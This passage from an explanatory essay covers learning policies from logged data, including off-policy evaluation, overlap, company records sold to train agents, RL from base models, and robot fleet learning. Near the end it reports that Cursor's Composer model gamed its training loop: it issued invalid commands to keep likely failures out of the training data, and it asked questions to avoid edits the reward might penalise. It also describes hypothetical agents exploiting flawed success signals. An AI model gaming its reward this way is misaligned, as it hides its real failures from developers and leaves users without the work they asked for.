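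A direct test would require a court to randomly release some defendants whom a judge would otherwise jail. Even the Dane County experiment left the release decision to the judges.

Lenders have the same problem because a refused applicant has no repayment record. A model trained on past borrowers therefore has data only on people the old rules accepted. Credit analysts call filling in the missing outcomes *reject inference*. Where loan officers differ in strictness and receive applications at random, the borrowers accepted by lenient officers can supply some of these outcomes, as with judges. A lender with one fixed cutoff has no such variation, but it can collect the missing data more easily than a court can, by lending to a random sample of applicants below the cutoff. If it lends $1,000 each to 500 of them and 20% never repay anything, it loses about $100,000 before interest and learns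 their default rate to within about 3.5 percentage points.

### Estimates checked against live traffic

Websites can often check an estimate from logged data by running the new policy and comparing the results. In an early example, Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, replayed a log of randomly chosen articles on Yahoo's front page. They kept only the visits where the random article was the one a new algorithm would have chosen. Click rates in these visits were close to those the algorithm achieved with live visitors. Random choice guaranteed overlap, and each visit involved a single decision, so a large log still contained plenty of matches.

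*Offline A/B Testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) compared several estimators with the results of live tests at the advertising company Criteo, where the logging policy was a working commercial system. The usual remedies for large weights, clipping them and dividing by their average, gave unsatisfactory compromises between bias and variance for product recommendations. The researchers could choose the estimators that best predicted the live results, an option that researchers working on sepsis didn't have.

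The Open Bandit Dataset lets outsiders run such checks. Saito, Aihara and colleagues introduced it in 2020 with data from ZOZOTOWN, the Japanese fashion site whose logs were also used in the test of embedding-based weights. For seven days in November 2019, the site ran two policies side by side. One chose items at random, and the other used Thompson sampling, a method that favours items likely to get clicks while still trying others. The data contain more than 26 million displayed items with their propensities. A researcher can estimate one policy's click rate from the other's log, then compare the estimate with the rate that policy actually achieved. In the campaign covering all products, users clicked on 0.35% of the items chosen at random and 0.50% of those chosen by Thompson sampling.

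*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes off-policy learning, rather than evaluation, at YouTube. The researchers used logged viewing to train a recommender that chose from millions of videos. Several earlier recommenders had produced the log, so the researchers estimated the propensities with a second part of the same network and capped the resulting weights. They also adjusted the weights because YouTube shows many videos at once. In a live experiment, this adjustment raised viewing time by 0.85% compared with ordinary importance weighting.

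The 0.85% gain is small, but it was measured among real users, whereas the AI Clinician's much larger gain is only an estimate. The live test shows that the corrected policy worked better than the uncorrected one, but not that anyone could have predicted the size of the gain from the log.

Live comparisons also show when a method fails. Tanaka and colleagues could measure the bias left in click-based weighting only because their video test had logs from both policies.

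Platforms have several advantages over hospitals and courts. Their software can randomise decisions and record the exact propensities, while researchers have to infer a doctor's or judge's propensities from incomplete notes. Many of their decisions stand alone, so weights don't multiply over a dozen steps. A click follows within seconds and a poor recommendation usually does little harm, so a company can easily test a new policy's short-term effects on a small share of visitors and withdraw it the same day. Effects that build up over months, such as users losing interest in the site, take much longer to appear in any test.

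The difference in scale is just as important. A site needs about 30,000 displays per policy to detect a rise in click rate from 0.35% to 0.50% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. ZOZOTOWN gets that much traffic in less than an hour. A trial needs about 9,300 patients in each group to detect a fall in sepsis mortality from 40% to 38% with the same power. The two groups together would be nearly five times the size of the 2026 vasopressin trial.

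## Can records of human work train AI agents to outperform the workers?

Office work also leaves logs, such as emails, chat messages, support tickets and code changes, which record what employees did and sometimes what resulted. AI companies now buy these records to train agents, programs that carry out tasks by using software and corresponding with people. An agent that learned from millions of past decisions might make better ones than the employees did.

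*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience, which it defines as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. Records of human work, such as an archive of other people's emails, don't fit this definition, so the argument doesn't depend on them.

They think imitating people can make an agent competent at many tasks but probably not superhuman at most important ones. New theorems and technologies lie outside the existing data, and a fixed dataset can't improve as the agent does. They also object to training an agent on experts' opinions of actions nobody has tried, because the agent then can't discover strategies that the experts underrate. They want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as exam results or energy use.

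A company's log can partly meet that last demand if it records measured consequences, such as whether a refund settled a complaint. But it records the consequences only of what employees did, and Silver and Sutton expect the largest gains to come from things nobody has done.

### The market in company records

The largest known sale of this kind involves Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction for its business data in August with a bid of $10 million. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reports that the data include about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, as well as audits, financial databases and project documents. George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026) also lists about 30 million lines of code. Google said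 the data could help improve its products and AI models, a more modest aim than outperforming the airline's staff.

A judge approved the sale in November, after Google had agreed to leave out employees' medical data, drug test results, and safety and disciplinary records, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*. The sale also excludes passenger profiles and loyalty records. There are good privacy reasons for these exclusions, but they remove some of the most useful outcome data. Safety records can show which decisions went wrong, and loyalty records can show whether a passenger who complained flew with the airline again.

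Smaller companies are selling their data too. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's article, describes a founder who got about $25,000 for his failed startup's code and expected another $15,000 or so for its messages and documents. SimpleClosure, the firm that arranged the sale, has handled more than 150 such deals. According to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), from the Chinese financial newspaper 科创板日报, the data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of the startup Warmly, but its founder declined. Constantin (2026) writes in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its Grok models.

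The biggest commitment comes from micro1, which trains AI models for others. It plans to spend $1 billion on company data in 12 months, according to *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026). It wants operating procedures, project histories, quality checks and records of how teams make decisions, and pays more than $1 million for highly unusual data.

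These prices reflect buyers' expectations rather than demonstrated results. MIT Technology Review reported that, as of October 2026, no company had released tests comparing training on real company data with the alternatives.

### Imitation, recorded outcomes and practice

Buyers can use the same archive in different ways. 科创板日报 gives the example of a fault that stops an employee from logging in to a website. A support ticket describes the problem, engineers discuss the cause in a chat, an email gives the solution, and a code change implements it. Together, these documents record one piece of work from beginning to end.

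An agent trained by imitation learns to produce the steps the engineers took. It needs no information about whether the repair worked. It can learn how people usually handle such faults, and averaging may remove mistakes that only a few engineers make. But it also learns any bad habit that most of them share.

A learner can learn from recorded outcomes only if the archive also shows whether the fault came back and contains similar faults that engineers repaired in different ways. It can then select the better repair for each kind of fault, or combine one engineer's diagnosis with another's solution. The engineers may also have discussed why they rejected other repairs. Their reasons are useful, but they are predictions, because nobody made those repairs.

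The records can also help developers build a practice environment, a simulated workplace where an agent tries tasks and sees the results. Surge AI and micro1 both buy data for this purpose. An environment can run real software, so it can test an agent's code change even if no employee ever made that change. But if developers built a simulated customer from the complaints desk's log, they would have to decide how often it responds well to a replacement. The agent would learn to send replacements if they chose 90%, but not if they chose 10%. Practice therefore gives an agent new evidence only where the environment responds as the real world would. Elsewhere, more practice gives the agent more chances to find actions that the simulation overrates.

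There appears to be no public comparison of these three uses on company records. The closest is the StarCraft test, where learning from outcomes did somewhat better than cloning. An agent that also trained by playing did far better than either, but it used much more computing power and practiced in the game itself. Nobody has an exact simulation of an airline's customers for an agent to practice on.

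### Overlap when every reply is unique

The complaints desk has three possible answers, but an agent that writes letters has a practically unlimited number. Even with only two choices for each word, a 100-word letter could take about 10³⁰ forms. A log of 10,000 letters, or even 100 million, will almost never contain the exact letter a new agent would write. Importance weighting on exact texts would therefore give nearly every new policy an estimate of zero.

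A language model trained on the staff's letters could assign each letter a propensity above zero, so overlap would technically hold. But the weight of a letter is a product over its words, as the weight of a sequence is a product over its steps. If each word of a 200-word letter is at most 1.05 times as likely under the new policy as under the staff's, the letter's weight can still reach about 17,000.

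For text, an analyst therefore has to judge overlap on features, such as whether a letter offers a refund, admits a mistake or sets a date. As with Saito and Joachims' embeddings, the log must contain letters with the same features as the new ones, written in the same kinds of situation, and a letter must affect the outcome only through those features. Adding features tends to make the second condition more plausible and the first less so. Three yes-or-no features give eight combinations, and the desk's 10,000 letters would supply an average of 1,250 examples of each. Twenty features describe a letter much better, but they give about a million combinations, of which the log can contain at most 1%.

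A rough check is to look for traits that separate the agent's letters from the staff's. Suppose 90% of the agent's letters promise a call from a manager, but only 1% of the staff's do. The logged letters with that promise then need an average weight of 0.9/0.01 = 90, so about 100 letters out of 10,000 have to represent 90% of the agent's letters. Other differences may not matter to customers, such as the agent using more semicolons, so the analyst needs some knowledge of customers to decide which ones do.

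The analyst also has to repeat the check as the agent learns. Suppose the analyst classifies letters only by whether they offer a refund, and 60% of the logged letters that offered one succeeded. Training can then lead the agent to write letters that no employee would send, such as a refund offer that blames the customer, while their estimated success rate stays at 60%.

Nick Heiner, who leads work on practice environments at Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that one company's chat history, if varied and deep enough, can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined. This makes sense in terms of coverage, because a million nearly identical refund letters narrow the margin of error for one kind of letter but add nothing about any other.

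### Missing reasons and missing outcomes

Like doctors and judges, employees don't record their propensities, so an analyst has to estimate them from the information the employees had at the time. Some of that information is missing from the archive because people also talk by phone and in person.

Suppose a manager listens to each complaint and gives the hard ones to senior staff, who write long letters, and the easy ones to junior staff, who write short letters. These are the success rates:

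| | Easy complaints | Hard complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Short letter | 80% | 30% (never tried) |
| Long letter | 90% (never tried) | 50% |

Long letters work better for both kinds of complaint. But in the log, short letters succeeded 80% of the time and long ones 50%, so a learner that doesn't know which complaints were hard will write short letters to everybody. As with the judge who jails everyone who behaves erratically, recording the missing information would prevent this mistake but reveal a lack of overlap.

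Outcomes are often missing as well. Many email conversations stop because the customer was satisfied or gave up. If a quarter of customers confirm that the problem is solved, a quarter complain again and half never reply, the true success rate is between 25% and 75%. Counting silence as success will train the agent to write emails that discourage people from replying.

Other outcomes arrive too late, or apply to too much work at once, to show which decision caused them. Spirit's collapse, for example, is one outcome for about 600 million messages. In *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*, Landymore asks whether anyone can learn to succeed from the records of failed companies. This is a serious worry for imitation. A learner that uses outcomes could still do well, because a failed company may have made many good decisions, and a log with both good and bad decisions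 is more useful than a log with only one kind. But the learner would need an outcome for each decision, which the bankruptcy doesn't provide.

Preparing the data for sale can make it harder to link decisions to their outcomes. To connect a promise made in March with a complaint in June, an analyst must know that both concern the same customer. This is still possible after names are removed if each name is consistently replaced with a code. micro1 may also rewrite some datasets so that they are less closely tied to the originals. That could do little harm to imitation, but it would spoil learning from outcomes if the rewritten results no longer matched the decisions.

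### Actions no employee could take

Agents are often expected to outperform people because they could do things that people can't. An agent could read all 10,000 earlier complaints before answering the next one, reply within two seconds at any hour, or write a separate ten-page explanation for each customer. No employee has done any of this, so the gap in the log is structural, and buying another company's records won't fill it.

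Extrapolating beyond what employees did is risky. If a complaints desk took between an hour and a week to reply, the log may show that faster replies resolve more complaints. A line fitted to those results would predict that two-second replies resolve the most. But customers might take an instant reply as a sign that nobody had read their complaint.

An action in the log may have a different effect when an agent takes it. The desk's apologies resolved 50% of complaints when a person wrote them. The same words may resolve fewer if customers know that an agent wrote them. In that case the consistency condition fails, because "apology" in the log and "apology" under the new policy are two different actions. The log then lacks overlap for everything the agent sends, even exact copies of the staff's letters. This matters less for work such as repairing code, which runs the same way whoever wrote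 it.

### Knowledge from outside the log

A large language model used at the complaints desk has already been trained on a great deal of text about refunds, replacements and annoyed customers elsewhere. It may therefore predict quite well how customers would respond to a replacement, even though the desk has never sent one. The proof about World A and World B allows for this, because it shows only that the two worlds can't be told apart using the desk's log alone.

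The model's prediction can be useful without being certain. Replacements resolve 90% of complaints in World A and 10% in World B. If the model gives World A a probability of p, the expected success rate of replacements is 0.1 + 0.8p, which is higher than the 60% for refunds whenever p is above 0.625. The desk's log can't change p, so a correct prediction would be due to the model's earlier training.

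Much of that training data consists of other people's logs. If thousands of shops have sent replacements and written about the results, the model has in effect pooled their experience. The best policy it can learn is then the best that anyone's data cover, rather than the best that one desk's data cover, provided the desk's customers resemble the others. That policy could easily outperform the staff of an ordinary company.

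For actions that nobody has taken, the model needs a correct general understanding of how things work. People sometimes manage this, as when engineers calculate a spacecraft's path before its first flight. Silver and Sutton doubt that human knowledge alone is enough. In their example, an agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that had learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent without such tests becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

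To measure how well a model predicts the results of new actions, a company could choose several it has never taken, write down the model's predicted success rate for each, and then try them on randomly chosen customers. The actions should be new enough that their results can't have been in the model's training data. It would also help to collect predictions from experienced employees and from the same model without access to the company's records. The difference in accuracy between the model's predictions with and without the records would show how much the records contributed.

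The test must include the actions that the model recommends most strongly, because the highest of many predictions is likely to be too high, as with the desk's twenty apology letters. Good accuracy on a random selection of actions would not reveal this error.

### The base model as a logging policy

Researchers who train language models are debating a closely related question about the models' own output. They first train a base model on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes answers to problems, a checker scores them, and training makes successful answers more likely. The base model is like the logging policy because training can reward a solution only if the model produces it. Unlike a fixed log, the data keep growing, and the policy that generates them changes.

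Preference data, which record people's choices between pairs of replies, are closer to a log. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that methods which only compare replies in a fixed dataset need data covering all possible replies to guarantee the best policy. Methods that also let the model write new replies during training need data covering only replies reasonably close to the starting model's.

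For problems with checkable answers, researchers dispute whether training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when given enough attempts. *ProRL* (2025) trained for longer on more varied tasks and reported successes on problems where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

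A finite number of failures can't show that the base model has no chance of success. If it fails 1,000 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If training then raised that rate to 50%, anyone who had made only 1,000 attempts would think the model had gained a new ability, and for practical purposes it would have. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how rare a solution has to be before we call it absent.

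Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out what rarity costs in a simplified setting. Each problem has one correct answer of N words, the model chooses among k options for each word, and training adjusts only the last layer of the network. A margin γ measures how clearly the correct next word differs from the others. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, training can reduce the chance of an error to ε with a number of checked answers proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

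(1/α + 1/ε)/γ².

1/α is the average number of attempts needed for the first success, and also the importance weight that the correct answer would have in a log of the base model's output. A model that guesses at random has α = k^(−N), so 1/α grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, no method that trains only on final results can greatly improve a standard base model's overall error rate without exponentially many checks. They call this limit the base model barrier.

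The barrier disappears if the checker scores each step instead of only the finished answer. A model that gets each step of a 50-step task right half the time completes the whole task correctly about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If it learns after each step whether that step was right, and can try again, it needs about two tries per step, or 100 in total. More generally, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially. In experiments that trained models on answers to which the base model gave almost no probability, checking only final results left that probability near zero, while checking each step raised it.

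These are worst-case results for a simple model and a single correct answer. Most office tasks have many acceptable answers, which makes α larger. But these tasks also take many steps, and usually nobody scores the individual steps.

Human work may be most useful as a source of steps that an agent wouldn't find by itself. *MINTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with corrections from a second model. In mathematics, the learner writes 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and the second model looks for the earliest mistake. If it finds one, it deletes everything from there on, writes a correction of at most 64 tokens and lets the learner continue. It can do this up to four times per answer. After an initial phase, the learner trains without help.

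If the learner gives each needed step a probability of at least 1%, three corrections can yield solutions up to a million times rarer than those it would otherwise find. On mathematics and programming tests, the method beat the strongest alternative by up to 9.44 percentage points. It worked best with a moderate number of corrections, because the learner struggles to learn from answers that are too unlike its own. The method avoids importance weights, which become unstable even when only a small part of an answer comes from a source other than the learner.

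An employee's email could serve the same purpose as one of these corrections. For example, an agent could learn from it to check the warranty before replying. The agent would still need to find out whether doing so helped in its own cases. In the experiment, an automatic checker supplied that information for every attempt.

### Why mathematics is different

In mathematics, an agent that can test its own attempts can get far with a modest collection of human work. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems have now proved theorems that no person had proved.

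So agents can go beyond the human work they started with. AlphaProof's success doesn't show that human proofs alone would have been enough, since it generated about a thousand proofs of its own for every one it began with. A mathematical agent can also try a step that appears in no earlier proof and learn at once whether it is valid, though a valid step may not help complete the proof. The correctness of a finished proof doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a failed attempt harms nobody.

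Programs can also check some office work, such as whether code passes its tests or accounts balance. An agent could practise these tasks and become better at them than the employees whose records supplied the exercises. The quality of the tests would still limit it, since code can pass them all and be useless to the customer. No program can supply the true outcome of a letter to a dissatisfied customer, so an agent has to send a new kind of letter to someone to find out whether it works.

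## How much deliberate experimentation does it take to fill the gaps?

The complaints desk could answer its question about replacements with a small experiment. Suppose it picks 1% of its 10,000 cases at random and gives each an apology, a refund or a replacement with equal probability. About 33 cases get replacements. About 30 of these succeed in World A and about three in World B, so the manager would hardly ever mistake one world for the other. Running the experiment would mean resolving about 11 fewer complaints in World B and about 16 more in World A. If the desk is in World A, switching from refunds to replacements afterward resolves 3,000 more complaints in every 10,000.

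Random choice also restores overlap for every policy that uses these three answers. If a share ε of decisions is random and spread evenly over K actions, every action has a propensity of at least ε/K in every situation, and no importance weight exceeds K/ε. At the desk, that limit is 300. Jiang and Xie note that systems that make one decision per case often include a little uniform randomness for this reason.

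### How the cost grows

The desk only had to compare three answers and tell 90% from 10%. Suppose a company randomises 1% of a million decisions evenly over 100 actions. That gives 10,000 random decisions and 100 trials of each action, enough to measure a success rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. With 50 equally common kinds of situation, each action gets only two trials in each.

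Two trials may still be enough to evaluate a policy. A policy that names one action for each kind of situation matches about 100 of the random decisions in total, so the company can estimate its overall value as precisely as that of a single action. Finding the best policy is much harder, because the company must compare the actions within each kind of situation. Detecting a difference of five points between two actions, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,570 trials of each:

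| Comparison | Random decisions needed | All decisions, if 1% are random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 actions overall | 3,100 | 310,000 |
| 100 actions overall | 157,000 | 16 million |
| 100 actions in each of 50 situations | 7.8 million | 780 million |

Reliably choosing the best of 100 actions takes even more random decisions, since some poor actions will look good by chance. Randomizing a larger share of decisions gets the answer sooner but doesn't reduce the total number of successes lost. If random decisions succeed 20 percentage points less often than the usual ones, making 157,000 of them loses about 31,000 successes, whether the company makes them in a day or a year.

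Sequences of decisions need more experimentation than single decisions. Suppose a complaint takes 20 messages, the desk has three kinds of message, and it normally makes the same choice at each point but randomises 1% of its messages. A policy that departs from the usual choice at one point matches at most one conversation in 300. With two departures it matches at most one in 90,000, and with three, one in 27 million. If the desk randomised every message, any particular sequence would turn up once in 3.5 billion conversations. Where the Markov property holds, the desk can try each message at each stage instead of trying whole sequences, which takes far fewer conversations.

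### Designing the log

Uniform randomness wastes data if the designer already knows roughly which policy to evaluate. Douglas and colleagues simulated a site with 10,000 items and a target policy that shows only the best ten. Estimates from 1,000 logged cases that used the ten items with the highest predicted success were about as accurate as estimates from 100,000 with uniformly random items.

They also derive the best propensities for IPS under different amounts of knowledge. A designer who knows neither the target policy nor the success rates minimises the worst-case error by choosing uniformly. One who knows only the target policy should simply run it. If both are known, each action's propensity should be proportional to

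π(a|x) √q(x,a).

In their example, one action succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the target policy takes the better action in only 10% of cases. The formula raises that share to 25% during logging. Logged decisions then succeed 30% of the time instead of 18%, and the estimate has about 24% less variance than one from testing the target policy directly.

The better action gets extra trials because IPS scores every failure as zero, whatever its weight, so only successes produce large scores. The advice therefore depends on where zero lies on the outcome scale. If failures counted as −1 and successes as 0, then by the same reasoning the better action's share of trials would fall to about 4%.

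In a small log, as we saw, leaving out a very rare action can lower the total error. Douglas and colleagues also prove that including an action is certain to lower the mean squared error if its propensity exceeds

1/[q(x,a)(n p(x) + 1)],

which roughly means that the designer expects at least one success with it in that situation. Take "always refund" at the desk. With one expected refund in 10,000 cases, the IPS estimate has a typical error of 0.77. Leaving refunds out gives an estimate of zero, which is off by 0.60. With two expected refunds the typical error falls to 0.55, and trying them becomes the better choice.

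Douglas and colleagues object that an estimate that is always zero is useless, however small its error, so they require overlap in their main results. They also tested designs that leave actions out, using a simulation with 100,000 items and a target policy that shows the 200 with the highest predicted success. With 1,000 cases, logging only the top 181 items gave the lowest error. A design that gave every item some chance of being shown had a mean squared error 28% higher. With 100,000 cases, the difference between the two designs almost disappeared. Leaving actions out can therefore suit a small log made for one known target policy, but it is a poor choice for a log that will also be used for other policies.

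### Optimism

A randomised log spends as many trials on hopeless actions as on promising ones. An agent that can act on early results can do better with *optimism*, which means choosing the policy with the highest upper confidence bound. It is the counterpart of pessimism, and its guarantee has almost the same proof. Suppose again that every estimate V̂(π) is within a margin R(π) of the true value. If π̂ has the highest V̂(π) + R(π) and π* is the best candidate, then

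V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + R(π*)
≤ V̂(π̂) + R(π̂)
≤ V(π̂) + 2R(π̂).

Under optimism, the loss is at most twice the margin of the chosen policy π̂, whereas under pessimism it is at most twice the margin of the policy we compare π̂ with. The optimistic guarantee is nearly useless with a fixed log, because optimism favors policies with wide margins. But an agent that runs π̂ collects data on it, which shrinks its margin.

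At the desk, the upper bound is 0.64 for refunds and 1 for replacements, so an optimistic agent sends replacements. In World B it soon stops, because the upper bound for replacements drops below that of refunds if four replacements all fail or only one of seven succeeds. By then, the desk has resolved two to four fewer complaints than it would have with refunds. Ruling out an answer that works 55% of the time would take about 600 trials, even if the desk knew the 60% for refunds exactly, and the desk would resolve about 30 fewer complaints over those trials. Practical methods use somewhat wider margins because they check the results after every case.

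### Could any dataset cover all the candidates?

For sequences, the agent also has to reach the situations it wants to learn about. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure how hard this is by asking how well the best possible dataset could cover all the candidate policies at once. They call the answer *coverability*:

C_cov = min over datasets D of max over π and (x,a) of d^π(x,a)/d^D(x,a),

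calculated separately for each step, with the largest value counting. They prove that it equals a sum that is easier to interpret. For each situation and action, take the highest probability with which any candidate policy reaches that pair, then add up these probabilities.

If the desk's candidates are "always apologise", "always refund" and "always replace", each answer's highest probability is 1, so the coverability is 3. If every candidate must apologise to at least 90% of customers, the coverability is at most 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. Candidates that mostly do the same things are easy to cover with one dataset.

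The 20-stage combination lock shows how coverability differs from the coverage of an actual log. At each stage the lock has two possible states, still moving or jammed, and two actions, so its coverability is at most 4. Someone who knows the combination could easily produce a dataset with good coverage, but a logging policy fixed in advance by someone who doesn't know it may almost never reach the last stage. By contrast, a 20-step tree with two actions at each step and branches that never rejoin has a coverability of about a million.

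Xie and colleagues prove that an optimistic agent can benefit from low coverability without knowing the ideal dataset. Their algorithm, GOLF, keeps every candidate value function that fits the data so far, acts on the one that predicts the highest total outcome, and adds the result to its data. Over T rounds, its average loss relative to the best policy is at most proportional to H√(C_cov log(|F|)/T), apart from logarithmic factors. The number of situations doesn't appear in this bound. In a video game with countless screens but few underlying states, coverability depends on the underlying states.

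The proof requires completeness, as did the guarantee for offline methods that count states. It also requires that a single dataset could cover every candidate policy. A pessimistic learner needs a log that covers at least one good policy. Such a log exists for every problem, since the best policy's own data cover that policy perfectly, so its existence can't make exploration easy.

### When each policy produces the next log

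Many developers use a simpler loop of deploying a learned policy, logging the results and retraining. The combined support of the logs can then grow over successive rounds, even if no single log has broad support.

Suppose the desk usually refunds 20% of the price but varies the amount by up to 10 points either way, so its log covers refunds of 10% to 30%. If larger refunds work better, the learner moves to 30%, and the next log covers 20% to 40%. After eight such rounds it reaches full refunds, which the first log didn't contain. But if customers find a half refund insulting, results get worse around that level and the learner stops raising refunds, even if full refunds would work best. Varying the refund amount also never tests sending a replacement instead.

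The support can also shrink. Suppose the current policy gives refunds to 1% of customers, refunds work 60% of the time, and a learner copies only the successful cases from each batch of 100. There is a 55% chance that a batch contains no successful refund. If that happens, the learner stops giving refunds, so later batches contain no refunds that could correct the mistake. Choosing a small share of actions at random, or training on all earlier batches as well, would prevent this.

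### Code suggestions and edits

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes such a loop from 2025. Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. A suggestion's expected reward is positive only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when the chance is lower.

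The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version to users and collects its data within 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the editor handles about 25 to 33 million requests. The logging and target policies are then almost the same, so large weights are hardly a problem.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before and rejected fewer. The improvement came more from withholding poor suggestions than from finding new good ones. The loop also leaves a gap like the one in the bail data, because nobody learns whether a user would have accepted a suggestion that the model withheld.

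Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor later applied the loop to Composer, a model that carries out coding tasks. Cursor can release a new version about every five hours, after checking it on standard tests. In a live comparison, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

This loop went wrong in two ways. At first, Cursor discarded examples where Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell until Jackson and colleagues noticed and changed the reward, since more data from the same loop would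 only have reinforced the habit.

### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Robots can't make millions of attempts an hour, but far fewer have been enough to improve skills they already had. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The robot starts with a policy trained on human demonstrations. People label each of its attempts as a success or a failure, and a second model learns to predict how long success will take. The policy then trains on all the data, with each action labeled by whether it beat a set threshold, and the developers have it produce actions that match the better label.

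For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots raised successes per hour by 50%. Each round of box assembly used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which a person could take over. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled after the second. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the data from the robots more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures.

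Amin and colleagues call their exploration "largely greedy". New actions come only from the policy's randomness and from people who take over. These people can demonstrate recoveries that the robot would never have tried, which extends the data's support. The researchers also restart each round of training from the original general model and reuse all the earlier data, which they found helps avoid drift.

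The largest of these experiments used up to 96 robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026) attributes it to researchers at Tsinghua University and two companies, Infinigence AI and AgiBot. The robots began with a policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections, according to *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026). After that, people only labelled the outcomes, reset the scene and monitored safety. The learner copied successful attempts, giving extra weight to the parts that resembled the moments before a failure.

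In the task of packing a phone and its accessories into a box, the fleet made 9,834 attempts in a single day. The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data:

| Phone packaging | Success rate |
|---|---|
| People operating the robots remotely | 75.0% |
| Starting policy | 79.2% |
| 16 robots, copying all successes equally | 64.2% |
| 16 robots, with extra weight near failures | 86.7% |
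| 96 robots, with extra weight near failures | 98.3% |

The final policies beat the remote operators on all five tasks, by 16.7 points on average. People using their own hands would be harder to beat. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleet also had more data. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of more attempts from the effect of more varied robots.

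Copying all successes equally left the policy worse than when it started. This fits the account of shrinking support, since most successes come from easy situations. But the researchers didn't measure how varied the robots' actions were, so other explanations are possible. Even with extra weight near failures, training on eight robots left the policy below its starting level on two tasks. The researchers suggest that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to match the failures.

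### Where trials are barred or slow

All these loops depend on failures that do little harm and show up quickly. Optimism is dangerous when failures are harmful or slow to appear, because an optimistic policy chooses an action for its best plausible result and ignores its worst. Douglas and colleagues describe earlier work on "safe" logging, which requires the average outcome to stay above a fixed share of what the current policy achieves. Even if every replacement failed, the desk could send them to 2% of its customers, or 200 in 10,000, and still keep 98% of its present results. But a limit on the average doesn't protect individuals, and a hospital couldn't justify a probably fatal treatment by giving it to only 2% of patients.

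Doctors can still randomise between treatments when they don't know which is better, as in the trial of earlier and later vasopressin. They can stop such a trial early if one group does clearly worse. The trial provides missing data on how two accepted practices compare, but a treatment that doctors expect to be harmful stays untried, even if they are wrong.

Slow outcomes limit the number of rounds. Composer's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 rounds a year, while a lender that waits five years to see whether loans are repaid gets two in a decade. With so few rounds, the lender has reason to try more varied actions in each one instead of making small changes from round to round. It could also use an early sign, such as missed payments in the first six months, if it assumes that a new lending rule affects early and late defaults in the same way. The log can support that assumption for old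 rules but not for a new one.

Some actions, such as releasing a new species into the wild, can't be tried on a small share of cases because they affect everyone at once or can't be undone. People can still experiment on parts of the problem, for instance in an enclosure, and use a model to predict the rest. They can also try the most reversible option first and see its results before committing to anything permanent.
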